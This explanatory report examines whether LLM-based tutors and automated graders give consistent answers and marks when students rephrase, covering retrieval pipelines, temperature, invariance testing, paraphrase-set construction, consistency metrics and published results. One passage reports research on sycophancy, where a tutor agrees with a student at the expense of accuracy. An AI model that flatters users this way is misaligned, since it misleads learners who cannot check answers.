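# AI tutoring and automated grading: keeping answers and marks consistent when students rephrase

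## How tutors and graders depend on a student's wording

An AI tutor answers a student's questions or guides the student through a problem. An automated grader gives a mark or written feedback on a student's work. Many of these programs now run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces an answer word by word from the text it receives.

Students often ask the same question or give the same answer in different words. In a computing course, one student asks about "Amdahl's law" and another, who doesn't know the term, asks why a program doesn't run twice as fast on two processors. In a physics test, one student writes that metal is a good conductor and another that it pulls the warmth out of your fingers. A teacher will normally treat the two wordings in each pair as equivalent, but an AI tutor or grader may not, even if it is right most of the time. A rephrasing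 changes the wording but keeps the meaning. A system is consistent if rephrasing doesn't change the substance of its answer or the mark it gives.

Many students could now run into this. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in its PISA 2025 tests of 15-year-olds that 46% of students in its member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. About one in five use them almost daily for schoolwork, according to *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same results. In the United States, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that between May and December 2025 the share of students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% in high school and from 30% to 46% in middle school, as K-12 Dive reports. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half of US teens have used chatbots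 for help with schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) gives a figure of 70%, from a survey of 1,017 teens in April and May 2026. The last two surveys asked about different things (chatbots in one, AI in the other), so the gap between them is a poor measure of growth.

In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, 94% said they use generative AI to help with assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). The most common such use was having a concept explained, at 61%. Younger students are more likely to use AI for answers than for explanations. In a survey of 3,000 US secondary students cited in *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026), 61% used AI to find answers to homework problems and 51% to explain difficult concepts.

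### A question on its way through a tutor

When a student types a question into a tutor, the model usually receives much more than the question. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes one system in enough detail to follow. By spring 2024, the system had reached about 2,000 students in six courses at three US universities. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now an old model, but the steps around the model do not depend on which model is used.

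The program first turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It has already done the same for the course materials, cut into chunks of 4,000 characters, and it typically fetches the two chunks closest to the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The program also compares the question with the stored homework, using an LLM to help decide whether the student is asking for a homework answer. If so, the student gets hints instead of a solution.

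The program then assembles the prompt, which is the full text sent to the model. It contains a description of the course, the conversation so far, the fetched chunks, the teacher's rules on things like tone, and finally the student's question. The model writes a reply, and the program formats it and adds links to the course material. The student sees a question and an answer on screen, with little sign of the steps in between.

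The student's wording therefore affects the answer before the model starts to write. Of the two questions about Amdahl's law, the one that names it will probably match the chunk that defines the law. The other may match it too, since embeddings are meant to capture meaning, but it may be closer to a passage on how processors are built. Only two chunks can be passed to the model, so a small difference in similarity can decide whether the definition is included. The homework check is also sensitive to wording. A student who pastes the exercise from the worksheet is likely to get hints, while one who describes it loosely could avoid triggering the check and get the full solution. A better model would not remove this difference, because it would still be given different instructions in the two cases.

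The conversation history also goes back into the prompt at every turn, so an odd phrase in a student's opening question is still part of the input several questions later.

### An answer on its way through a grader

A grader's prompt is more rigid. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is a benchmark built from 14 sets of marked student work, and its prompts are fairly typical. The prompt first gives the model the role of an expert evaluator. It then gives instructions on how to reason about the answer, worked examples (in one version, five answers with their marks), the question, and the student's answer. The last line restricts the output to the mark alone. In practice, a school would also include its rubric, the written criteria for awarding marks.

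Suppose a test asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. The rubric gives one mark for stating that both spoons are at the same temperature and one for stating that metal conducts heat away from the hand faster. One student writes, "They are the same temperature, but metal is a better conductor, so it takes heat from your hand faster." Another writes, "Neither is really colder. The metal just pulls the warmth out of your fingers quicker." Both deserve two marks. The two prompts differ only in the student's answer, but the first answer shares its vocabulary with the rubric and the second shares almost none. The model has to match the second answer to the rubric by meaning, then give its whole judgement as a single digit.

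Short-answer grading means marking answers of a few words to a few sentences for their content. Essay scoring covers longer writing and usually judges its quality as writing, including its coherence and argument. In short-answer grading, two wordings of the same correct content should get the same mark, and any difference is an error. In essay scoring, the wording is part of what the test measures, so a clumsier version of the same argument may deserve a lower mark. A fair test of an essay scorer therefore has to change the wording without changing the quality, which is much harder to do. The two categories can also overlap. One of the datasets that Seuti and Ray Choudhury group with short answers consists of English writing tasks completed by Chinese school students, including formal letters and short essays.

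### Why fixing the randomness leaves the problem in place

An LLM generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than looking up a stored answer. It converts the prompt into tokens and calculates a score for every token that could come next. The program turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the calculation runs on the exact tokens in the prompt, changing a word means it starts from different numbers.

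The picking is where chance comes in. If z is a token's score, its probability is

exp(z/T) / (the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the program strays from the likeliest token. At a temperature of 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. As T approaches zero it takes the top token every time.

Suppose that, for the spoon question, the model assigns the textbook-style answer a 55% chance of a mark of 2 and a 45% chance of a mark of 1, and assigns the everyday answer the reverse. At a temperature of 1, the first student gets full marks in 55% of runs and the second in 45%, so their average marks over many runs differ by a tenth of a mark. At 0.1, the setting Seuti and Ray Choudhury used for their main runs, the chances of full marks become roughly 88% and 12%. At zero, the first student always gets 2 and the second always gets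 1.

Removing the randomness makes the grader repeatable, but it also turns a small difference in the model's probabilities into a full mark's difference between the two answers every time. This is easy to miss because a vendor can truthfully report that the same answer always gets the same mark. If the model instead gives a mark of 2 a 99% probability for both answers, the wording hardly matters at any temperature. Only testing can show how often real systems are nearly evenly split between two marks.

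Seuti and Ray Choudhury isolated variation due to chance by keeping the worked examples fixed and querying each model three times. They isolated variation due to the choice of examples by setting the temperature to zero and changing the examples between runs. An exam body can control both of these sources of variation, but not how students write.

A tutor's reply involves hundreds of these picks, and each one becomes input to the next, so two wordings of a question will almost always produce different sentences. This is harmless by itself, but it becomes a problem when one reply contains the right explanation and the other doesn't.

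### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Accuracy measures how often a tutor or grader is right. If teachers have marked 100 answers to the spoon question and the grader gives the teachers' mark to 92 of them, its accuracy on that set is 92%. Liu and colleagues examined something close to this for their tutor when they sampled 200 conversations per course and judged most of the replies correct and helpful. But each question appeared only in the wording its student typed, so the result doesn't show how the tutor would have replied to a rephrased version.

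Consistency means treating inputs with the same meaning the same way. A grader that gives both spoon answers 1 out of 2 is consistent, but wrong both times. Measuring consistency requires sets of checked rephrasings and a careful choice of what to count. Run-to-run variation can be measured with a single input. If a grader marks the textbook-style answer five times and gives it 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2, the differences can't come from the wording. Anyone who compares two phrasings on one run each risks mistaking this variation for an effect of wording.

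Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the way a mark is interpreted and used, so unlike the other terms, it applies to a use of the marks and not to the grader alone. Suppose a school reads the spoon mark as a measure of understanding physics, but the grader rewards the word "conductor". The mark then partly measures vocabulary, and the school's reading of it is unsound even if the grader is always consistent. A test can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. The New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes the state's tests as a way to determine grade-level proficiency, and adds that they are not designed for frequent progress monitoring.

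### Help, practice and marks that count

Inconsistency does more harm when the student cannot try again. A student who finds a homework-help reply confusing can ask again in other words. Practice feedback also allows a second attempt, although a wrong mark may lead the student to revise the wrong topic. A mark that counts towards a grade, admission or a diploma depends on a single wording, written under time pressure.

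Computers already give many such marks. Gibson (2024), in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reported that New Hampshire's testing company typically scored most essays by computer and sent 15% to 25% to people, until the state paused the practice that year. According to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, an automated system alone scored about 90% of student essays on New Jersey's state tests in 2025. For its new tests in spring 2026, the state planned to have AI score most of the writing and people read responses the system flagged as "unusual" or "borderline". The contractor, Cambium Assessment, assumed that 25% of responses would go to human scorers. If the two percentages count the same thing, the human share was due to rise from about 10% to 25%. The tests went ahead, and the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring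 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026) lists August 17 and September 18 as the release dates for the score reports.

New Jersey's automated scorer, supplied by Cambium Assessment, does not use generative AI, a state spokesperson said in a news story carried by GovTech. The plan was to train it on marks that people had given to practice tests the previous autumn. Cambium has described its engines as neural networks, and automated scoring in general as modelling the scores that human raters assign. An engine that outputs a score directly does not choose words at random, so its scores for the same essay should vary little or not at all between runs. It still computes the score from the exact text, so rewording could change it. The quality checks that the spokesperson described compare machine scores with human ones, which tests accuracy on the essays students wrote but not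 consistency when an essay is reworded.

New Jersey's 11th-grade test counts towards graduation. Its writing part is one extended task, scored for conventions and for composition. According to the New Jersey Department of Education, an additional human scorer automatically reviews a student's writing if the student finishes within two points of the passing score of 450 and received the lowest possible score on both writing rubrics. A student on 449 whose composition score is one step above the lowest does not get this review under that rule, but can still retest, take a substitute exam or file a portfolio appeal.

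### Why the student is badly placed to notice

Many AI users can check an answer, as a programmer does by running code, but a student asking what a concept means usually can't, because they don't yet understand it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, call tutoring "high-trust and low-verification" for this reason. They focus on sycophancy, agreement with a user at the expense of accuracy, which they separate from ordinary factual error. A student who writes "my notes say I'm right" is pressing the tutor to agree, which goes beyond rephrasing, but in both cases a confident wrong reply looks to the student like a confident right one. Common Sense Media found that 25% of the teens who use AI take an answer from it for schoolwork and use it unchanged.

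Beginners also lack the standard phrasing. A student who can ask about Amdahl's law by name has already learned part of the topic, and a retrieval step that matches questions to course notes will tend to work better for that student. The students who most need the explanation are likely to word their questions least like the notes. They also often ask when nobody is available to help. Liu and colleagues found that use of their tutor stayed high through the evening and night.

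Each student sees the result of only one wording. A tester can submit ten versions of a question and compare the replies, but a student who has received a fluent answer has no reason to try a second version. According to the OECD, 83% of 15-year-olds say they check the credibility of their sources, but this habit may not help much because the chatbot is the same source however the student words the question. Judging the answer itself is a different skill, and students from better-off homes more often report having learned it at school.

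## Choosing test questions and measuring consistency

A tester who submits several wordings of a question has to decide beforehand which differences between the replies count as faults.

### What has to stay the same

When students rephrase a question, the tutor's reply must keep the same facts, including any conditions attached to them, the same verdict on the student's step, and the same amount of help. If two students both write 6 ÷ ½ = 3, and one asks "is this right?" while the other asks "did i mess up", both need to hear that the step is wrong. Giving one a hint and the other a full solution is a fault even when both replies are correct, because the second student can copy the solution instead of doing the work. Testers can easily miss this, since both replies pass a check for correctness.

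A tutor's replies can vary in reading level, examples and length. It may explain division with pizzas to one student and with litres of juice to another, and it may say "quotient" to a student who used the word first. But a simpler reply can't leave out a condition that the answer needs to be true. For example, "Dividing by a fraction makes numbers bigger" is easy to read but false for fractions such as 3/2.

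For a grader, both the mark and the rubric points behind it have to stay the same. The feedback can use different words as long as it points to the same mistake.

A student's method is part of the question's content. Two students solving the same programming problem in different ways need different help, even if their messages look alike. *MUSE* (2026), a test of programming tutors, measures how often a tutor supports the solution the student has proposed. One version of Google's Gemma model supported the student's idea only 51% of the time when it was correct. A tutor that steers every student to the same solution would look very consistent in a careless test. To avoid rewarding this, a tester should keep the student's method fixed within each wording set (a question and its checked rephrasings).

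### Eight wordings of a question about fractions

Suppose the concept is why dividing by a fraction can make a number larger. 6 ÷ ½ asks how many halves there are in 6, and since each whole contains two halves, the answer is 12. Any number between 0 and 1 fits into a positive number more times than 1 does, so the result is larger than the starting number. Students might ask about this, or about something close to it, in these ways:

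| | Student's wording | Same question as wording 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why can dividing by a fraction make a number larger? | (original) |
| 2 | how come 6 ÷ ½ is 12?? thats more than i started with | Yes |
| 3 | Why is the quotient greater than the dividend when the divisor is a proper fraction? | Yes |
| 4 | My calculator says 5 ÷ 0.25 is 20. Why did it go up when I divided? | Yes, if the class has learned that 0.25 is ¼ |
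| 5 | Does dividing by a fraction always make a number larger? | No. The answer is "no", since 6 ÷ 3/2 is 4 |
| 6 | Why do you flip the second fraction when you divide? | No. It asks why a method works |
| 7 | Why does multiplying by a fraction make a number smaller? | No. It asks about another operation |
| 8 | why does it get bigger when u divide fractions | Unclear |

Shared words are a poor guide to whether two questions mean the same thing. Wording 5 shares eight of its ten words with wording 1 but has a different meaning. Wording 2 means the same as wording 1, although they have no words in common.

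*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), a study of factual questions, requires rephrasings to have "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions". This works well for questions like "What is the capital of France?" but is harder to apply to "why" questions. A more practical rule for teaching is to write out a complete answer to the original question and ask whether a teacher would accept it as a complete answer to the rephrasing, with a different example if necessary. Wordings 2, 3 and 4 pass, but wording 6 doesn't, because a student can understand why 6 ÷ ½ is 12 without knowing why flipping the fraction works.

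Wording 8 is ambiguous. The student may mean dividing by a fraction, or dividing one fraction by another, as in ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. If they mean dividing a fraction by a whole number, the result gets smaller, so the question rests on a mistake. A good tutor would ask which one the student means or cover the likely meanings. Ambiguous questions belong in a separate set, with that behaviour as the expected result, because in the main set they would produce conflicts that aren't errors. In *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026), a study of a university chatbot used for practising audits, one student suggested that the bot should ask for a clearer question when it doesn't understand, instead of replying "Yes, of course".

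Whether two wordings match can also depend on course conventions. Wording 3 is true only for positive numbers, since −6 ÷ ½ is −12, which is smaller than −6. In a class that hasn't covered negative numbers, a teacher will treat wordings 1 and 3 as the same question, while an algebra teacher may want the condition stated. Courses also differ on whether "log" means base 10 or base e, and whether 0 is a natural number. The expected answer should follow the course, and the tutor should have the same course materials and conversation history for every wording. If the tutor searches its materials before answering, the search should run normally each time, because the test is also meant to detect differences in search results between wordings.

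### Invariance tests

The basic method comes from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it to language models with a tool called CheckList. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses a set of simple cases to check one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test changes the input in a way that should change the output and checks that it changes as expected.

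For the fraction question, wordings 1 to 4 make an invariance test and wordings 5 to 7 can serve as directional tests. A tutor needs both kinds of test. One student in the audit course complained that slight changes to a question "would yield the same response", and a tutor with that fault would still do well if given only invariance tests.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that CheckList compares two outputs with each other, without needing a correct answer for reference. Invariance tests therefore take little preparation, because a school can run them on questions that have no model answer. However, a tutor can pass by making the same mistake every time. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that among the smaller of their 34 models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. So consistency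 needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, a team responsible for a commercial product used CheckList and found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. In another, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### Building the wording sets

The best starting material is questions students have typed in course forums, emails to teachers or earlier tutor logs, with names removed. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a tool that drafts replies for teachers to edit. Its developers tested it on a benchmark of student questions before release and can run later models on the same questions.

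Real questions matter because those written by a language model may be too easy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests. On average, the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or wrongly split words, lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 (an older model) by about 6.5 percentage points. The most damaging model-written paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. Models may cope better with paraphrases than with typos, but Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a model that paraphrases a question may standardise its language and so make it easier to answer. If so, a test built only from such paraphrases would overstate how well the tutor handles rephrased questions.

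Some questions are also unsuitable for rephrasing. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, dropped questions that came with a reading passage, had a blank to fill in, ran to more than three sentences or had fewer than ten words. Very short questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning. These filters are sensible for the original questions in a set, but applying them to students' own versions would be a mistake, because those are often short and badly punctuated. Choi then kept only questions that a small Llama model reliably answered correctly in some versions but not in others. The resulting test is good at exposing weaknesses, but its rate of inconsistency can't be used to estimate the rate on ordinary questions.

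Most test sets will need extra wordings from a language model. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, giving it a different instruction each time. Some instructions asked for structural changes, such as reordering clauses or substituting safe synonyms, and others asked for a formal, casual or inquisitive tone. For a tutor, a tester might also ask the model to avoid the technical term or to write like someone still learning English. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. Such paraphrases are useful for finding faults, but they would overstate how often ordinary students encounter those faults.

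The next step is to discard near-copies, which make a tutor look stable without testing anything. Faghih and colleagues divided the number of words two versions share by the length of the shorter one, and kept only rephrasings that scored below 0.8. "Why can dividing by a fraction make the number larger?" shares nine of its ten words with wording 1, so it scores 0.9 and is discarded. Yu and colleagues show that paraphrasing models differ in how much they vary the wording and how often they keep the meaning. Qwen3-4B kept the meaning in 98% of its rephrasings but scored only 0.40 for diversity, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning in just 65%. The larger DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning in 96% and scored 0.88 for diversity. A very high pass rate on meaning can therefore be a sign that the model hardly changed anything.

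The remaining rephrasings go through two checks of meaning. In the first, a judge model assesses whether people could use the original and the rephrasing interchangeably. In the second, a smaller model estimates whether each text follows from the other, which researchers call two-way entailment. Testing both directions is meant to catch lost conditions. For example, "x is a whole number" follows from "x is a positive whole number", but not the other way round. Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

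Preferably, one model should write the rephrasings and another should judge them. Faghih and colleagues first used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs, and on school-style maths problems human annotators agreed with the result 92.4% of the time. When they also required a second model to accept each rephrasing, agreement rose to about 97.7%. The stricter check reduced the average number of wordings per question from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini.

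Teachers should then check a sample. In the Faghih study, five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the subject. These figures don't measure how often two people would agree with each other, so it is worth having two teachers judge some of the same pairs. Even a few faulty rephrasings can affect many sets. If 5% of rephrasings are faulty and each set has five, about 23% of sets will contain at least one faulty rephrasing. A school with 100 concepts could reasonably check all 500 rephrasings, which would take a teacher a little over four hours at 30 seconds each.

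Teachers are also needed to keep good wordings that the software is likely to reject. Wording 1 asks about fractions in general and wording 2 asks about 6 ÷ ½, so an entailment model could easily classify them as not matching. Automatic checks work better on generated rephrasings than on real questions from students.

The same procedure works for testing a grader, using students' answers. The tester collects real answers to a question, adds rephrasings, and asks teachers to mark every version against the rubric without knowing which versions came from the same answer. A version stays in the set only if it earns the same rubric points as the original. In the spoon question from the previous section, replacing "metal conducts heat away faster" with "metal is colder to touch" would lose a mark, so a grader should treat the two differently.

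### When the rephrasing is at fault

A bad rephrasing can make a consistent system look unreliable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes an example from its own tests of models that judge other models' output, a task close to grading. In an earlier version of the test, most wordings asked whether a text was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors. For an accurate text, the right answer was "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The scoring program compared only the words "yes" and "no", so it marked a judge that answered both questions correctly as inconsistent.

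They recognised the fault because the apparent rate of contradiction was almost identical for every model, whereas real weaknesses usually vary between models. When all systems fail on the same wording, the tester should check the wording first. A school could easily make the same error by asking "Is this step right?" in one version and "Is there a mistake in this step?" in another.

Faults in a test can also hide inconsistency. The earlier JudgeSense test always put the better of two texts first, so a judge that always chose the first text scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the test. A simple precaution is to calculate the score a system would get if it ignored the content, for instance by giving every answer the same mark.

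### The formulas, worked through for 100 concepts

Suppose a tester has N concepts, and concept i has mᵢ wordings, including the original, numbered 0. Each reply gets a label, here "right" or "wrong", and yᵢⱼ is 1 if the reply to wording j of concept i is right and 0 if it is wrong. I(...) is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Most of the measures below follow Faghih and colleagues' definitions, with plainer names for some of them.

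The last column applies them to a tutor tested on 100 concepts, each in six wordings. The tutor answers correctly in all six wordings for 80 concepts, in four for 12, and in none for 8. It answers the original wording correctly for 88 concepts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ₀ | 88% |
| Average accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ yᵢⱼ | (80 × 6 + 12 × 4) / 600 = 88% |
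| Majority-vote accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ I(the most common label is "right") | 80 + 12 = 92% |
| Strict accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ I(yᵢⱼ = 1 for every j) | 80% |
| Best-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ I(yᵢⱼ = 1 for at least one j) | 92% |
| Mismatch rate | (1/N) Σᵢ I(the original's label differs from the most common label) | 4% |
| Conflict rate | (1/N) Σᵢ I(the set contains at least two different labels) | 12% |

To work out the mismatch rate, we start with the 88 concepts for which the original wording succeeds. The tutor always gets 80 of these right, so the other 8 must come from the group of 12. That leaves 4 concepts in that group for which the original wording fails although most wordings succeed.

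For 12 concepts, the tutor's answer depends on how the student asks, and a student who asks about one of them in a randomly chosen wording has a one in three chance of a wrong answer. Over all concepts, the tutor is wrong 12% of the time. Eight percentage points come from concepts it never gets right, and four from its sensitivity to wording. Because original and average accuracy are equal, a vendor who reported only those two figures could give the false impression that wording makes no difference.

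A second tutor could answer all six wordings correctly for 88 concepts and none correctly for the other 12. Its average accuracy would match the first tutor's at 88%, but its strict accuracy would also be 88% and its conflict rate zero. In a follow-up paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice between two such systems depends on whether users can easily spot a failure and try again. If they can, best-case accuracy matters more, and the first tutor is better, at 92% to 88%. Students who are learning a concept usually can't tell that an answer is wrong, which favours the second tutor.

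Strict accuracy also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Adding a wording can lower it but never raise it, and the reverse is true of best-case accuracy. Lunardi and colleagues found that the number of different answers grew with each added rephrasing, whichever end of the list they started from. A strict accuracy of 90% therefore means little without the number of wordings tested.

The follow-up paper gives a correction for comparing tests that use different numbers of wordings per concept. If c of a concept's m wordings succeed, the chance that k wordings picked at random all succeed is C(c,k)/C(m,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For the 12 unstable concepts and k = 2, this chance is 6/15, or 0.4. The first tutor's strict accuracy on two wordings would be 80 + 12 × 0.4 = 84.8%, compared with 80% on six.

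Other measures are narrower. Yu and colleagues look only at questions that a model gets right in the original wording, and count how often at least one of five rephrasings makes it fail. For the first tutor this is 8 out of 88, or about 9%, which is useful to anyone who has only seen a demonstration with textbook questions. Romanou and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in correctness occurs within questions and how much between them. In the example the total variance is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. The part within questions is 0.12 × (4/6) × (2/6) = 0.0267, so wording would account for about a quarter. Choi takes the standard deviation of accuracy across three versions of each question, averages it over all questions and converts the result to a logarithmic scale. That works for comparing models, but a school would probably find the conflict rate easier to interpret.

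Before the test, the tester needs to choose the number of wordings and the set of labels. An even number of wordings can produce a tie in the majority vote, so the tester needs an odd number or a rule for ties. If the only labels are "right" and "wrong", the 8 concepts that always fail count as consistent, even if the tutor gives six different wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues calculated their maths results with these two labels and again with each different wrong number as its own label.

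### Separating wording from chance

The 12 unstable concepts might not be sensitive to wording at all. A tutor with a two-thirds chance of answering correctly on every run, whatever the wording, would get four out of six right on average, and one run per wording can't rule this out. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they describe their figure for the effect of wording as an upper limit. Chance can be a large factor, at least in open-ended work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for about 10% to 34% of the variation in output, depending on what the study measured.

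The remedy is to submit identical wordings more than once. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each item to a model four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. They then calculated

effect of wording = (agreement between different wordings) − (agreement between repeats of the same wording)

A negative result means that rewording lowers agreement more than chance does. On a task of rating summaries from 1 to 5, a Claude Haiku model agreed with itself 79% of the time across wordings and 99.8% of the time across repeats of the same wording, so rewording lowered its agreement by about 21 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 62% of the time across wordings, but only 67% of the time across repeats. Its estimated effect of rewording was 5 points, small enough to be chance. Without the repeats, DeepSeek would have looked more sensitive to wording than Haiku.

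That doesn't make it the better grader, because its marks vary even when the wording stays the same. If repeated marks already disagree often, rewording can lower agreement only a little further, so a real effect of wording can go undetected. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about wording when agreement between repeats is below 90%. A school could adopt the same rule and fix low agreement before testing the effect of wording.

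The method also applies to tutors. If a tutor is right in five runs out of five with one wording and in one out of five with another, the wording is almost certainly responsible. If it is right in about three out of five with each, chance is the better explanation for its varying answers. In the follow-up study, answers differed in correctness more across wordings than across repeats of the same wording for 11 of 12 combinations of model and test.

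Setting the temperature to zero reduces the number of repeats needed, but some are still necessary because the servers' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. In the same study, repeated runs with random sampling turned off still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

However, more repeats won't average away the effect of wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts due to the test item, the wording and the repetition. Each part shrinks only as the tester adds more items, wordings or repetitions, respectively. A hundred runs of the textbook wording therefore give a very precise result for that wording only.

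### Comparing explanations in free text

Numerical answers to maths questions are easy to compare if the program treats 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. Explanations are harder to compare, because two correct explanations of why 6 ÷ ½ is 12 may share hardly a sentence, so comparing their wording will produce many false conflicts.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the inconsistency reported in earlier research came from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions with 12 wordings of the instructions. With rigid scoring on a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared the meaning of the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For maths, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well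 as the judge.

This is a good reason to score by meaning, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to a sample of questions, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under all 12 wordings. They take this as a sign of stability, but by the definition above it is a conflict rate of 27%, which was not visible in the steady average.

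To test an AI tutor, a teacher can write a short checklist for each concept. For the fraction question, the checklist might cover whether the reply explains that division counts how many times the divisor fits into the number, says that this works for fractions smaller than 1, and contains a false statement, such as one that wrongly uses "always". It should also record the level of help, from a hint to a full solution, and label refusals and requests to clarify separately. The judge fills in the checklist for each reply without seeing the others, and a program compares the completed checklists. Asking a judge directly whether two replies are "consistent" is quicker, but it leaves the judge to decide what matters.

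The judge is also a language model and shares the tested system's sensitivity to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording judges' instructions changes their verdicts, and that no single wording works best everywhere. The instructions therefore have to be identical for every reply in the test. Faghih and colleagues used four judge models for factual answers and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including the two they considered strongest.

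Small errors by the judge add up over a set. If it mislabels 2% of replies at random, about 11% of six-wording sets will appear to contain a conflict even when the tutor is perfectly consistent. Judge errors could therefore account for nearly all of the 12% in the example, so a teacher should read the replies in every flagged set before concluding that the tutor is inconsistent.

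## How often models change their answers to rephrased questions

Rephrasing usually moves a model's average accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it changes the answers to many individual questions. Faghih and colleagues found this when they ran their wording sets through 13 models. Four were from OpenAI, and the other nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (two from Meta's Llama series and seven from Alibaba's Qwen series). They turned off random sampling so that a change of answer would reflect the wording and not chance.

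### Facts and mathematics

They used four sets of questions. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts with short answers, and TruthfulQA covers topics on which many people hold a false belief. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems, and MATH-500 of harder, competition-style problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had these results:

| Question set | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Conflict rate |
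|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

On the school maths problems, the model's accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and it gave conflicting answers in about 15% of the wording sets. The 15% figure may be too low, because the paper lists GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. If 15% of sets conflict, 87.2% can't be right, because a set with conflicting answers can't also be always correct, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. The 70.0% figure implies a conflict rate of about 26%.

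Faulty rephrasings, by contrast, probably make models look less consistent than they are. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on this set, although their accuracy on the original wording ranged from 63% to 95%. As with Bellibatlu and colleagues' faulty test, such similar losses suggest that some of the rephrasings had changed the problem. When Faghih and colleagues kept only rephrasings that GPT-5 also accepted, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate (how often its answer to the original wording differs from its most common answer) fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. Bad rephrasings may therefore explain a good part of the instability in strong models but very little in weak ones.

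Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. On SimpleQA's factual questions, judging by the most common answer, rephrasing turned 11.3% of GPT-4.1's right answers into wrong ones or refusals, and 7.2% of its failures into right answers. Because the model failed more questions than it got right, each shift affected about 4 questions in every 100, and the two cancelled out. GPT-4.1 answered 49% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but only 25% in every wording.

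The conflict rates for facts and maths aren't fully comparable because factual answers had a third possible label, "not attempted". Some conflicts are therefore between a wrong answer and an admission that the model doesn't know. GPT-4o declined to answer 56% of SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 64% across all wordings. A student who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, so this kind of inconsistency does less harm than an unexpected wrong answer.

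### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models give more consistent answers to maths questions. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The conflict rate on GSM8K fell from 48% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest. Size helped less on SimpleQA, where the rate was 47% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 35% for the largest. The smallest model had a rate of only 8% on SimpleQA, but that model declined to answer about 90% of the questions and got none of the original versions right.

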